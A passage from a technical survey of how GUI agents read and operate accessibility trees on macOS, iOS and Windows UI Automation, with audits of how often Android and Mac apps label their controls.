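macOS turns this access off by default, and the user has to allow it app by app. A program without permission gets an error when it tries to control another application. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, written for ordinary users, describes the alert that appears on the first attempt and warns that the permission also opens up contacts, calendars and other information.

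An agent may rely on a permission granted to a different program. In the Apple forum thread *AXIsProcessTrustedWithOptions not prompting for permission*, a developer explains that an app running in Xcode's debugger depends on Xcode's permission. Similarly, an agent started from the Terminal usually relies on the Terminal's permission, as does every other command run there. Developers in the thread also report that the permission alert failed to appear for apps in Apple's App Sandbox, which the Mac App Store requires. Their reports conflict across macOS versions and signing certificate types, so a developer would have to test the exact build.

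Permission to read the accessibility tree does not automatically include the other permissions an agent needs. OpenClaw, an agent with a Mac app, checks separately for Accessibility, Event Posting (simulated input) and Screen Recording. Apple has been changing these categories. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) describes a single "Device Control and Data Access" switch in macOS 27.2 that covers both screen recording and app control. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a beta of macOS 27.3 divides that switch in two.

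Accessibility permission can fail even when it looks valid. During the macOS 27 betas, a developer reported in the forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent* that after they turned the permission off and on again, the program's own check showed that it had access, but its requests for elements silently failed. Another developer found that the same switch worked normally in a later test. An agent that finds no elements in a window full of buttons should therefore try a well-labelled application, such as one of Apple's own, before it concludes that the application's developer left the labels out.

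### Pressing "Send" on each system

On the iPhone, a VoiceOver user swipes until the screen reader says "Send, button" and then double-taps anywhere on the screen. iOS then sends the element an activation request. If the app has no special code for that request, iOS sends a tap to the element's activation point, which is (340, 82) in the example.

An agent that uses WebDriverAgent needs three requests, shown here in shortened form:

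```
POST  /element               find a button labelled "Send"
POST  /element/{id}/click    press it
GET   /source                read the screen again
```

For the first request, XCUITest searches the app's accessibility elements. For the second, it finds a point where the button can receive a touch and simulates a finger there, so the app receives a touch at a position even though the agent chose its target by name. The third returns the new tree, which the agent can check to confirm that the message window is gone.

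A permitted program on the Mac can avoid positions altogether:

```
app    = AXUIElementCreateApplication(process number)
button = search app's windows for role AXButton
         and title or description "Send"
if AXEnabled of button is true:
    AXUIElementPerformAction(button, AXPress)
read the windows again
```

AXPress can press the button even if another window covers it, and Liu and colleagues' software uses it instead of a click when both are available.

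Like Android's click action, though, AXPress can appear to succeed but have no effect. In 2005, a developer reported on an Apple mailing list that AXPress made a dialog's button visibly go down, but the dialog stayed open. Cheeseman (2005) replied that this seemed fairly common and suspected that the cause was how the target application implemented the button. The exchange is old, but the cause he suggested could affect any application that handles a real mouse click differently from an accessibility request.

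### Screen Recognition

VoiceOver has little to read when developers leave out labels and elements. In iOS 14, released in 2020, Apple added a feature that infers the missing elements from an image of the screen. Zhang, de Greef and colleagues described the feature in *Screen Recognition* (2021).

Apple researchers collected 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps, and annotators drew a box around each interface element and recorded its type. The researchers used these examples to train a model that finds elements in a screenshot and is small and fast enough to run on the phone. Other models and rules then recognise text and common icons, estimate whether an element is selected or can be tapped, group related items and put everything in a sensible reading order. VoiceOver can use the result much as it uses accessibility information from a developer.

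The detection model reached a mean average precision of 71.3%. The researchers counted a match when the model's box sufficiently overlapped an annotator's box. For each kind of element, average precision combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of real elements that it finds. The mean weights every kind equally, so a rare control counts as much as ordinary text. The score is not the percentage of all elements that the model found, and it does not cover the later steps that supply names and reading order. In a study with nine screen-reader users, the feature made some previously inaccessible apps usable.

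Screen Recognition infers a "Send" button's bounding box, text and probable role from the screen image, and estimates its state from its appearance. The button lacks the developer's hint and custom actions because they are not in the image, and VoiceOver has to activate it by tapping its position. The resulting tree therefore has many of the limitations of a screenshot, and Apple does not offer it to other apps.

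Apple's researchers continued this work with models that combine vision and language. *Ferret-UI* (2024) answers questions about a screen and locates elements that a user describes. A pixel-based element detector produced much of its training data. The model also processes enlarged halves of the screen so that small icons stay legible. *Ferret-UI Lite* (2025), a smaller model for use on a device, found the right position in 91.6% of cases on ScreenSpot-V2, which tests grounding, the ability to locate a single described target. This result is not comparable with the 71.3% from 2021, which measured detection of every element on the screen. Locating a single target is usually closer to what an agent needs to do.

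### How researchers test iPhone agents

Apple's restrictions affect what published results on iPhone agents measure. In the *OS-Omni* benchmark from November 2026, every iOS task starts from a fresh copy of a simulator, and the agent's taps go through Appium and XCUITest. Mac tasks start from a copy of a virtual machine. Shen and colleagues note that the simulator and the virtual machine both need Apple hardware. An Android emulator runs on ordinary Linux servers, which makes running many tests in parallel easier.

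The choice of apps is also narrower, because shopping, banking and travel services need accounts and payments, and their content changes, which makes them hard to use in repeatable tests. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications themselves, which support 180 of the benchmark's 300 tasks across all platforms. The researchers control the accounts and data in these applications, but cannot use them to learn how well the developers of popular iPhone apps label their controls.

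A test harness can supply both an accessibility tree and the means to tap. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots by default, so its best iOS success rate, 41.7%, is for an agent that sees only screenshots and acts through the harness.

The harness also has powers that no App Store app has. A company offering the same agent to iPhone owners would need each of them to turn on Developer Mode, install a signed test program and connect the phone to a computer, unless Apple provided another way.

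## What Windows UI Automation exposes

On Windows, an agent that the user starts can request the accessibility tree of most other programs through UI Automation, without a test harness or a change in the settings. UI Automation also distinguishes kinds of action in more detail than Android or the Mac does. A checkbox, a drop-down list and a "Send" button all respond to a click, but UI Automation gives each a different set of methods.

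### One tree for the whole desktop

The root of the tree is the desktop, and its children are the windows of running applications. Chromium's *UI Automation*, a guide for the browser's developers, explains that clients and providers do not communicate directly. Windows combines the elements from every open application into one tree, so an agent can find an email program and a spreadsheet from the same starting point.

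This tree rarely exists in full. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview*, it might contain thousands of elements, and some parts are built only when a client needs them. A client limits its request by choosing a scope, such as the desktop's direct children or everything inside one window. Microsoft's *IUIAutomationElement::FindAllBuildCache method (uiautomationclient.h)* warns that searching everything below the desktop could crash the client with a stack overflow. An agent should therefore find the right window first and search inside it.

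The client can also filter the tree using three standard views. The *raw view* contains every element and closely follows the way the developer built the interface, so a button from Win32, the old native Windows toolkit, has a different raw view from one made with Windows Presentation Foundation (WPF), a newer toolkit for .NET applications. The *control view* leaves out panels and decorations that only arrange other elements. It keeps anything that informs the user or accepts an action, along with toolbars, list headers and dialog text. The *content view* is smaller still. It contains mainly the information itself, such as the values in a drop-down list, and omits text that only labels another control.

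The control view suits most agents because it is closest to what a person perceives on the screen. But each provider specifies which of its elements count as controls, so a developer's mistake can remove a working button from this view. If a button appears in the screenshot but not in the control view, the agent's program can look for it in the raw view. Developers can find such gaps with Microsoft's free Inspect tool, which shows the standard views of any open window.

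### Types, properties and events

An element's role in UI Automation is its *control type*. Microsoft's *Control Types and Their Supported Control Patterns* lists 40 of them, including Button, CheckBox and Thumb, the part of a scroll bar that the user drags. Developers can also use a Custom type and describe the control in words.

Elements of every type have general properties, such as the name, the bounds and whether the control is enabled. AutomationId, another general property, holds an identifier set by the developer, much like a resource identifier on Android. More specialised properties, such as whether a box is checked, belong to the control patterns described below. Clients can only read properties. Microsoft's *UI Automation Properties for Clients* explains that they have to call a method of the appropriate pattern to change a control.

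A client can subscribe to events instead of repeatedly reading the tree to look for changes. It can limit the subscription to one list or dialog, and providers can skip events that no client has subscribed to. However, Microsoft's *Subscribing to UI Automation Events* warns that the standard providers for Win32 and Windows Forms, another .NET toolkit, do not report every property change. A text-changed event can also arrive when the text has not changed. An agent can respond to an event by reading the screen again, but it also needs a time limit on waiting in case no event arrives.

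### Control patterns

A *control pattern* is a set of methods and properties for one kind of behaviour. A client asks an element which patterns it supports and then works through those patterns. Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview* lists 32, including patterns for spreadsheets, drag and drop, and comments in a document. Seven of them cover most of what an agent does:

| Pattern | What the client can read | What the client can do | Typical control |
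|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | Nothing further | Start the control's one action | "Send" button |
| Value | Current value, and whether it is read-only | Replace the value | Text field |
| Toggle | On, off or indeterminate | Move to the next state | Checkbox |
| ExpandCollapse | Whether the control is open | Open or close it | Drop-down list |
| SelectionItem | Whether the item is selected | Select it, or add or remove it from a selection | File in a list |
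| Scroll | Position, and share of the content in view | Scroll by steps or to a percentage | Long list |
| Text | Text and its formatting | Select a passage | Document |

Control patterns are more useful than a "clickable" flag because an agent can use them to learn how a control behaves before pressing it. For example, four items in the same menu can look almost identical in a screenshot but support different patterns. "Print" might support Invoke because it runs a command, "Recent files" might support ExpandCollapse because it opens a submenu, "Word wrap" might support Toggle because it turns a setting on or off, and "Large icons" might support SelectionItem because the user chooses one icon size from several.

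**Invoke** is for controls that perform a single, unambiguous action and keep no state afterwards. A control can combine it with other patterns. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* gives the example of Excel's Fill Color button, where Invoke fills the selected cells with the current colour and ExpandCollapse opens the palette. An agent that clicks by coordinates has to hit the correct part of the small button to choose between these actions.

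**Value** lets a client fill a field in one call if the control is enabled and not read-only. It also works for some controls that are not text fields. For example, a colour picker can accept the string "yellow" and convert it to the colour, so an agent does not have to find the yellow square.

**Toggle** has no method for choosing a state directly. According to Microsoft's *Toggle Control Pattern*, a control must go from on to off, then to indeterminate if it has that state, and then back to on. A client that wants a three-state box to be on when it is off therefore has to call Toggle twice. The safe procedure is a short loop:

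```
repeat up to three times:
    read ToggleState
    if it is On, stop
    call Toggle
```

**ExpandCollapse** has separate methods for opening and closing, so an agent can open a list without risking a click that closes it. The contents of a closed list can be missing from the tree. Microsoft's *ExpandCollapse Control Pattern* recommends that providers keep them there, but accepts that some applications generate them only when the list opens. An agent that doesn't find "PDF" in a closed list of file types should open the list and search again before reporting that the format is unavailable.

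**SelectionItem** lets an agent select an item without opening it. Select clears any earlier selection, according to Microsoft's *ISelectionItemProvider interface (uiautomationcore.h)*, while AddToSelection keeps it. To choose three files, an agent can call Select on one and AddToSelection on the other two, without holding Control. Invoking a Word document in the same list would open it.

**Scroll** measures position from 0 to 100 and also gives the share of the content that is in view. Suppose a list has a vertical view size of 25, so a quarter of it fits on the screen. The agent needs four views to read all of it. The first is at position 0 and the last at 100, so if the scale is even, the step between views is:

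100 / (4 − 1) ≈ 33.3

Calling SetScrollPercent with 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100 shows the whole list once. An agent might use slightly smaller steps so that no row falls on a boundary. If a control cannot scroll in one direction, its position in that direction is −1.

**Text** lets a client read a document as a continuous stream, by character, word, line or paragraph, along with its fonts and colours. According to Microsoft's *About the Text and TextRange Control Patterns*, providers should include text outside the visible area where possible, so an agent may be able to read a long contract without scrolling. The pattern cannot insert or change text, so an agent needs Value or simulated typing for that.

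The patterns an element supports can change. A text box supports the Scroll pattern only while it holds more lines than it can display, so an agent should check again after adding text. Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about some requirements. The page on the Text pattern lists it as required for every edit control, but the list of control types marks it as conditional. An agent's program should check each element's patterns instead of inferring them from its type.

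### Reading across process boundaries

Reading one property at a time is slow, as Microsoft's *Caching UI Automation Properties and Control Patterns* warns, because each property needs its own round trip between the agent's process and the application's. If an agent wants five properties from each of 400 elements, it needs:

400 × 5 = 2,000 calls

That figure leaves out the calls needed to move from one element to the next. A *cache request* replaces them with one call that returns all the chosen properties for all the chosen elements:

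```
request = CreateCacheRequest()
request.AddProperty(Name)
request.AddProperty(ControlType)
request.AddProperty(BoundingRectangle)
request.AddProperty(IsEnabled)
request.AddProperty(AutomationId)
request.AddPattern(Invoke)

nodes = window.FindAllBuildCache(Descendants, all, request)
```

A Windows component that runs inside both processes handles the transfer. The application still has to produce 2,000 values. Microsoft notes that WPF and custom controls benefit most from the request, and standard Win32 controls less.

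If a developer sets a cache request's scope to an element's children, the cache leaves out the element itself. Caching a pattern does not cache that pattern's properties, so a program has to request the toggle state explicitly to find out whether a box is checked. A client can also request cached data without live references to the controls, which is enough for writing out a linearised tree. But to call Invoke on one of those elements later, the client has to find the element again.

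Cached data is a snapshot, like an Android node, so the client has to request a new one when the interface changes, usually after receiving an event.

Caching does not work for the Text pattern, so a client that reads a 3,000-character document one character at a time makes 3,000 calls. It can also request the whole text in one call, but that call may be slow on a long document. Microsoft recommends reading text in blocks of moderate size. With 500-character blocks, the same document takes six calls.

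### Where the nodes come from

The quality of a node depends partly on the toolkit used to build the control. Standard Win32 controls are older than UI Automation, so Windows includes proxy providers for them. WPF controls have their own providers. In either toolkit, as on the other platforms, a developer who draws a custom control from scratch also has to describe its contents.

Many applications still expose their interfaces through Microsoft Active Accessibility (MSAA), which dates from the Windows 95 era. MSAA gives every element one role from a fixed list and a small, fixed set of properties. It was also slow for clients outside the application. According to Microsoft, some makers of accessibility tools ran their own code inside the target application to gain speed, which was difficult and risky.

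Microsoft's *Architecture and Interoperability* describes how Windows connects UI Automation with the older MSAA. A *bridge* lets MSAA clients read UI Automation providers, and a *proxy* lets UI Automation clients read MSAA applications. An agent that uses UI Automation relies on the proxy to read these applications, and the proxy adds a pattern called LegacyIAccessible to their elements. The pattern's main method, DoDefaultAction, does whatever the control normally does when a user activates it. That is often enough to press a button, but the agent learns little more than that the control is clickable. Developers can use the IAccessibleEx extension to add selected UI Automation properties and patterns to an old application's MSAA code without rewriting the application.

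The translation can lose or distort information. LibreOffice, the open-source office suite, uses IAccessible2, an extension of MSAA, and according to its developer notes on Collabora's code server, the proxy passes on only some properties, methods and events. In Firefox, the proxy inserts spaces between elements where the page has none, according to a comment in Mozilla's test code.

Browsers have recently stopped depending on this translation. In *Native UI Automation for Windows in Chromium*, Beaudry (2025) announced that Chromium-based browsers provide UI Automation directly from version 138, and wrote that the translation layer had added delay and made the tree less reliable. Shortly afterwards, in *Intent to ship*, Teh (2025) set out Mozilla's plan to turn on Firefox's own provider by default in version 143. An experiment that read Chrome through UI Automation before version 138 may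 therefore have worked from a poorer tree than it would get now.

### Filling in a "Save as" dialog

Suppose a user asks an agent to save a new text file as "minutes.txt", and the editor's "Save as" dialog is open. The dialog below is a simplified illustration based on Microsoft's rules for each control type. A real one also has a folder list, a search box and several toolbars.

```
Window     "Save as"         Window, Transform
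  ComboBox "File name:"      ExpandCollapse, Value
    Edit   "File name:"      Value, Text       value "Untitled.txt"
  ComboBox "Save as type:"   ExpandCollapse, Selection
  Button   "Save"            Invoke
  Button   "Cancel"          Invoke
```

The agent's program starts at the desktop and narrows the search at each step:

```
desktop = GetRootElement()
editor  = desktop.FindFirst(Children, Name = "Untitled - Editor")
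dialog  = editor.FindFirst(Children, Name = "Save as")
field   = dialog.FindFirst(Descendants,
              ControlType = Edit and Name = "File name:")
button  = dialog.FindFirst(Descendants,
              ControlType = Button and Name = "Save")

if field is enabled and Value.IsReadOnly is false:
    field.Value.SetValue("minutes.txt")
read field.Value again
button.Invoke()
look for the "Save as" dialog and any new dialog
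```

Each search needs the control type because two elements are named "File name:", a combo box and the text field inside it. The combo box also contains the arrow that opens a list of earlier names. Microsoft expects a parent element like this to support the patterns of its parts, which don't have to support them too. If the text field lacks the Value pattern, the program should try the combo box before typing.

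To change the file type, the program would expand the other combo box, find the new type in the list and call Select. It should do this before setting the name, because some editors change the file's extension when the type changes.

As with Android's click action, a success code from Invoke does not show that the task succeeded. Microsoft's *IInvokeProvider::Invoke method (uiautomationcore.h)* requires the call to return without waiting for the action to finish. If "minutes.txt" already exists, the editor will probably open another dialog asking whether to replace it. The user did not mention replacing anything, so the agent should stop and ask.

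That extra dialog can also freeze an agent. If the provider breaks the rule and does not return at once, the client is blocked until the dialog closes, so it cannot close the dialog itself. Running the call on a separate thread with a time limit avoids this deadlock.

If the save succeeds, the dialog closes and the "Save" button disappears from the tree. Reading the button's name after that may produce an error. The program should expect this error and instead check whether the dialog is still open or whether the editor's title bar shows the new name.

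### Access from Python

Few agent developers write these calls themselves. Many use pywinauto, an open-source Python library that its developers made for automated testing. The same task takes a few lines:

```
from pywinauto import Application

app = Application(backend="uia").connect(title="Untitled - Editor")
dialog = app.window(title="Untitled - Editor").child_window(
    title="Save as", control_type="Window")

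dialog.child_window(title="File name:",
                    control_type="Edit").set_edit_text("minutes.txt")
dialog.child_window(title="Save", control_type="Button").click()
```

In pywinauto, the setting "uia" selects UI Automation. By default, pywinauto uses an older method based on window messages, which works for traditional Win32 controls but finds little inside a WPF application or a browser.

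In pywinauto's UI Automation backend, set_edit_text uses the Value pattern and click uses Invoke. The library also has click_input, which moves the real mouse pointer to the control and clicks, and type_keys, which simulates the keyboard. An agent can therefore choose a target from the tree and act on it with mouse and keyboard input, which helps when an application doesn't respond to the pattern call.

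The library looks up an element when the script acts on it and retries for a few seconds if the element is not there yet, which covers the short delay before a dialog opens. Its print_control_identifiers method prints the tree below a window, giving a developer a quick first look at what an application exposes.

An agent's program can turn a window's descendants into a numbered list for a language model, as in the Android alarm example, and call the matching pywinauto method on the element the model chooses. Microsoft's research agents UFO and UFO2 access Windows applications through pywinauto, and the benchmark Windows Agent Arena also gives its agents the UI Automation tree. pywinauto normally fetches live values when it reads properties, so a simple loop over a large window makes many calls between processes.

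### Windows beside Android and the Mac

The three platforms offer similar information about a standard button and differ more in how a client gets it and acts on it:

| | Windows | Android | Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Desktop, with all application windows | Active window, or a list of windows | One application at a time |
| Reading in bulk | Chosen properties for a whole subtree | Up to 50 nodes per batch | Several attributes of one element |
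| Acting | Methods of each control pattern | Actions on nodes, and gestures | A few general actions, and attributes that the client can set |
| Events | By type and part of the tree | By type and app | By type, for an application or element |
| User's consent | None for ordinary applications | User turns on the service | User allows each program |

A developer who writes one agent for several systems cannot translate every call from one system to another. Avalonia, a toolkit for building applications that run on both Windows and the Mac, documents which calls correspond. According to its *IExpandCollapseProvider Interface*, the Windows method for collapsing a control matches a Mac attribute that the client sets to false. Scrolling to a percentage has no Mac equivalent in Avalonia, so an agent on the Mac would have to scroll another way.

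### What process privileges restrict

Windows gives each process an *integrity level*, and a process cannot use UI Automation on a process with a higher level. Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* describes the cases. Programs normally run at medium level, so an agent can read the user's email program, browser and editor. A program started with "Run as administrator" runs at high level, so the agent cannot read its controls. The agent may still see the window in a screenshot, but it cannot click or type in it because Windows also blocks simulated input from lower-level processes.

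Screen readers need to reach such windows, so Windows has an exception for them called *UIAccess*. The developer has to sign the program, declare the exception in its manifest and install it in a protected location such as Program Files. Even then, the program can read an administrator's windows only if a user with administrator rights started it. Microsoft reserves UIAccess for assistive technologies, which appears to exclude a general-purpose agent.

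A user can instead run the agent as an administrator, which gives it the same level as those windows. A mistaken command, such as one that deletes the wrong folder, could then succeed where Windows would otherwise have blocked it.

Neither approach reaches interfaces that run at the still higher system level. When a task needs administrator rights, Windows asks the user for consent in a dialog that it protects from other programs, so that malicious software cannot approve its own request. By default this dialog appears on a separate desktop, which ordinary screenshot programs cannot capture either. An agent installing software therefore has to wait for a person to press "Yes".

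## Audits of how much the trees leave out

Every platform has a field for a control's name, but developers decide whether to fill it in. Audits of real applications measure how often they do. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test GUI agents. *Content-description coverage*, the share of elements needing a content description that have one, was 17.74% in a collection from 2017 and 57.27% in one from 2024.

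### Which elements need a description

The 2017 collection, Rico, holds 66,261 screens from a crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. The 2024 collection, AndroidControl, holds recordings of people following written instructions on a phone, with the accessibility tree captured at each step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used half of its files, containing 7,623 recordings and 49,822 screens from about 700 apps. Coverage ranged only from 55.84% to 59.23% across those files, so including the other half would probably not change the result much.

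The two collections together gave them 17,373,614 elements, but only about two million of these count towards the coverage figures:

| | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Elements parsed | 6,371,389 | 11,002,225 |
| Visible and with a positive area | 2,862,639 | 6,831,063 |
| Need a content description | 502,585 | 1,462,544 |
| Have one | 89,146 | 837,536 |
| Coverage | 17.74% | 57.27% |

Under their rule, a visible element needs a description if it meets all of these conditions:

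- It is not a layout container or a web view.
- It shows no text.
- It is an image, or the user can operate it.

On the invented alarm screen from the Android example, four elements need a description: the overflow button, the two switches and the "Add alarm" button. The times don't need one because a screen reader can read their text, and the rows are exempt as containers. Only "Add alarm" has a description, so coverage is 25%.

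The two researchers checked the rule by coding 300 elements by hand, each without seeing the other's answers or the program's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce and equals 1 when two coders always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On whether an element had a description, lacked one or didn't need one, they agreed 93.3% of the time. Their kappa of 0.91 implies a chance agreement of about 26%:

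(0.933 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.91

The raters' agreement on elements' roles had a kappa of 0.96. Of their 20 disagreements about descriptions, 11 were over whether an element that lacked a description needed one. That often depends on whether a picture is decorative or conveys meaning, which the tree does not record.

### Coverage by type of control

Coverage varies widely between kinds of element:

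| Elements that need a description | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

The last row overlaps with the first two and covers buttons and images that the user can tap, such as a gear icon that opens the settings. A missing description is hardest to excuse there, because the control has a function but no text describing it.

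Input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers) have the lowest coverage, partly because developers are right to leave some descriptions out. *An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility* (Ross, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that an editable text field should have hint text rather than a content description, because TalkBack may read the description out instead of what the user has typed. Rico does not record hints, but AndroidControl does, and counting them as names raises its input coverage only to 30.99%. This figure may still understate coverage of text fields, because Android can return an empty field's hint as its text, and the rule then drops the field from the elements that need a description.

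Checkboxes are a clearer problem. Ross and colleagues found that 64.9% of standard checkboxes in Rico had no label from any source they could check, including visible text. Many developers put the caption in a separate element beside the box, as in the alarm list.

### Why both figures are lower bounds

The coverage figures count every image without text as needing a description, even if it is only a background pattern. Coverage would be higher if the researchers could exclude decorative images. The figures also leave out other sources of a name, such as a label linked from another element or the text of a child element. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 17.74% and 57.27% as lower bounds.

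A description can also be present but useless. Some are placeholders, which only name the type of control ("button"), repeat the developer's internal identifier, or consist of a single character or a number. These made up 10.25% of Rico's descriptions and 1.95% of AndroidControl's. Treating them as missing lowers coverage slightly, to 15.92% for Rico and 56.15% for AndroidControl. This keyword rule can't detect a fluent description of the wrong function, so the share of useful descriptions could be lower still.

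The bound also applies only to elements in the tree. If a game draws twenty buttons inside one node, the audit has no record of them and can't count them as unlabelled. Coverage can therefore understate how well developers label the nodes they expose while overstating how much of the screen an agent can read.

### Has labelling improved?

Coverage is 39.5 percentage points higher in the newer collection, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't treat the gap as evidence of seven years of progress, because the collections differ in more than their dates. The full AndroidControl release covers 833 apps, chosen so that people could demonstrate tasks in them, and these are probably better maintained than the apps in Rico's broad crawl. The capture methods and Android versions also differ. The gap stayed between 29.6 and 40.2 points under all five versions of the rule they tried, so the collections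 do differ in coverage. However, changing the rule can't show whether that's because the apps are newer or because they were chosen differently.

Measuring change requires following the same apps over time. For *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*, Fok, Zhong and colleagues (2022) crawled 312 popular apps repeatedly between December 2019 and March 2021. They counted each distinct image or image button once per app, however many screens it appeared on, and recorded a failure if any of its appearances lacked a label. On average, 55.6% failed. The failure rate for image buttons fell from 47.3% to 39.1%, but the rate for plain images, which were more numerous, barely moved, from 59.4% to 59.1%. Overall, there was no detectable improvement. Sixteen months is a short period, but the result gives reason to doubt that better habits among developers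 explain the whole 39.5-point gap.

Other audits from around the same time found widespread gaps. Ross and colleagues examined 5,721 Rico apps with image-based buttons and found that 46% of the apps lacked labels on more than 90% of those buttons. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) reports that more than 77% of 10,408 apps from Google Play had at least one unlabelled image-based button. These percentages and the coverage figures are not directly comparable because they count different things. For example, an app with one unlabelled button out of fifty is included in the 77% but not in the 46%.

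Popularity does little to predict which Android apps have good labels. *Unblind Your Apps* found that apps with more installations were not better labeled, and Fok and colleagues found the same for apps with more downloads. In Rico, apps rated above 4.5 had slightly lower coverage than apps rated below 3.5 (17.61% against 19.38%). An agent's developer therefore can't assume that a well-known app has a complete tree.

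### The elements that demonstrations touch

AndroidControl also shows which controls people used, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these with the other elements on the same screens. The recordings contain only the coordinates of each tap, so the researchers tried to match each tap to the deepest element at that point or, if that element was not clickable, to the nearest clickable element above it in the tree. This worked for 99.92% of taps.

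Among tappable graphics without text, 69.96% of those that people tapped had a description, 9.0 points more than the others on the same screens. About 5.5 points of this gap arose because people tapped more on screens with better-described icons, and the other 3.5 because they tended to choose icons with descriptions within a screen. The gap was 7.4 points when the researchers kept only taps that landed directly on a clickable element, so the rule for matching taps to elements does not explain most of it.

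The result depends on which elements are compared. Among all elements that need a description, coverage was 2.7 points *lower* for those people touched than for those they didn't. But most of the untouched elements were images that nobody could tap, so this gap is weak evidence about how people choose between controls.

This selection effect could flatter an agent that relies on the tree. If a benchmark takes its targets from demonstrations, it asks the agent to find icons that are easier to identify by name than the rest. Suppose, with invented success rates, that an agent finds 90% of described icons and 60% of undescribed ones:

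icons that people touched: 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 60 = 81%  
other icons on those screens: 0.61 × 90 + 0.39 × 60 ≈ 78%

The benchmark would overstate the agent's accuracy on the other icons by about three points. It may also overstate accuracy in real use, depending on what users ask for. People may avoid some undescribed icons because they don't need them, in which case the touched icons are the fairer sample. The effect also comes from one dataset, and an agent in a live benchmark may take a different route from the demonstrator's.

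### Mac and iPhone applications

*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) audited 99 popular free Mac applications and a random sample of 452 others. People inspected each application with the boxes from its accessibility tree drawn on the screen, and rated its support as full, partial or none. Full support meant that every visible element was in the tree with a correct box, and that related elements were grouped sensibly. Partial support meant that some elements were present but some boxes were wrong or groups were missing. An application had no support if its tree contained no elements, or only the three buttons that close, minimise and enlarge the window.

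| | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular applications | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
| Random sample | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its introduction gives different figures for the random sample (33%, 27% and 40%) and does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, about a third or less of the sample had full support, and popular applications did better, unlike on Android.

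The audit was lenient because the reviewers did not check whether elements had names. But an application could also lose its "full" rating over missing groups alone, even if an agent could still press every button in it, which made the audit strict about structure. The "none" rating is the most informative for an agent's developer, because it identifies applications where the tree gives an agent almost nothing to work with.

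Screen Recognition found that 59% of iPhone app screens had at least one element with no match in the accessibility tree, and 94% of apps had at least one such screen. These figures again count screens and apps with any gap, so they don't show how many elements were missing.

Muryn and colleagues built Screen2AX to fill such gaps on the Mac by generating a tree from a single screenshot. A detection model finds buttons, images, links and text areas, OCR reads the text, and another model describes each button that has no text. A second detection model finds groups, which the program arranges into a hierarchy. F1, a measure that combines missed and false results, was 77% for the connections between elements in the generated trees, but only 31% for the individual elements at the ends of the branches.

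Screen2AX also tested how the quality of a tree affects a model's choices. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, received text descriptions of 166 Mac screenshots, without the images, and had to choose which element to click for a short command. It chose correctly for 16.9% of commands with the Mac's own tree and for 33.7% with the tree from Screen2AX. With the same detected elements in a flat list, it scored 30.7%, so most of the gain came from the elements and their descriptions rather than the hierarchy.

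The model and the commands stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that a poor tree causes errors when the model has no other source of information. It doesn't estimate how often current agents fail, because each command needed only one click, the model was old, and more than half of the commands in the full dataset were for icons, which are the elements most often missing names.

### Why nodes are missing or wrong

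Games and cross-platform tools account for many of the emptiest trees. In Ross and colleagues' audit, 7.9% of apps exposed an average of at most one element per screen that TalkBack could reach. Every element they identified from the Unity game engine was in one of these apps, as were 75% of those from Apache Cordova, which builds phone apps from web pages. These tools can draw the interface themselves without describing it to Android. Fok and colleagues excluded apps without a usable tree, so their 55.6% probably underestimates the problem across all apps.

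The tree can describe some parts of an application well and leave others opaque. In the video editor CapCut, according to Liu and colleagues, it covers menus, dialogs and export controls, but an agent has to work visually on the timeline, the preview and the handles for trimming clips. Remote desktops are an extreme case, like the mirrored phone in *OS-Omni*.

Text can also be missing when a developer supplies it as an image. Ross and colleagues show a button on which a sighted user sees the word "send", but the button has no label because the word is part of an image. OCR could read the word from a screenshot.

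Developers' tools influence how many labels they write. At the time of Ross and colleagues' audit, Android's standard code checker warned about missing labels but still allowed apps to be built without them. It gave no warning for floating action buttons, the round buttons that mark a screen's main action, and 92.8% of these had no label. But only 4 of 309 Facebook login buttons lacked one, probably because Facebook supplied the label with the button.

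A tree can also contain too much. Muryn and colleagues describe Mac applications whose trees keep elements that have disappeared from the screen, or mark controls hidden behind a pop-up as visible. An agent may then choose a button that no longer exists. Some elements have the wrong position, so a click at the centre of the box misses. Others have the wrong role, for example when a developer builds a button from a table cell.

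Timing causes similar errors on Android. Fok and colleagues found that Android often signalled a screen change before the new screen was complete, so their crawler waited five seconds after every action.

Duplicates make it harder to choose between nodes. In one graphing app that Ross and colleagues examined, the buttons for drawing different figures were all labelled "Tool Image". Every button had a description, so the app would pass a coverage count on these buttons, but an agent reading only the tree could not tell them apart. Developers also sometimes make both an element and its container clickable. Google's voice-control service numbers clickable elements much as set-of-mark does, and Ross and colleagues show a picture to which it gave seven numbers.

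Some programs build a full tree only when they detect assistive software, because keeping one up to date takes processing time. Chromium-based browsers do this, as do the many desktop applications built on Electron, a toolkit that runs web pages as applications. So an agent's first request may return an almost empty tree. On the Mac, a client can ask an Electron application to build its tree by setting the AXManualAccessibility attribute. An agent or auditor that doesn't do so could wrongly conclude that the developer had left the controls out of the tree.

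### From a missing label to a failed task

Coverage describes single elements, but a task usually requires several. If each icon tap had the 70% chance of a description that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured, and the taps were independent, the chance that a task with three of them would involve at least one undescribed icon would be:

1 − 0.70³ ≈ 66%

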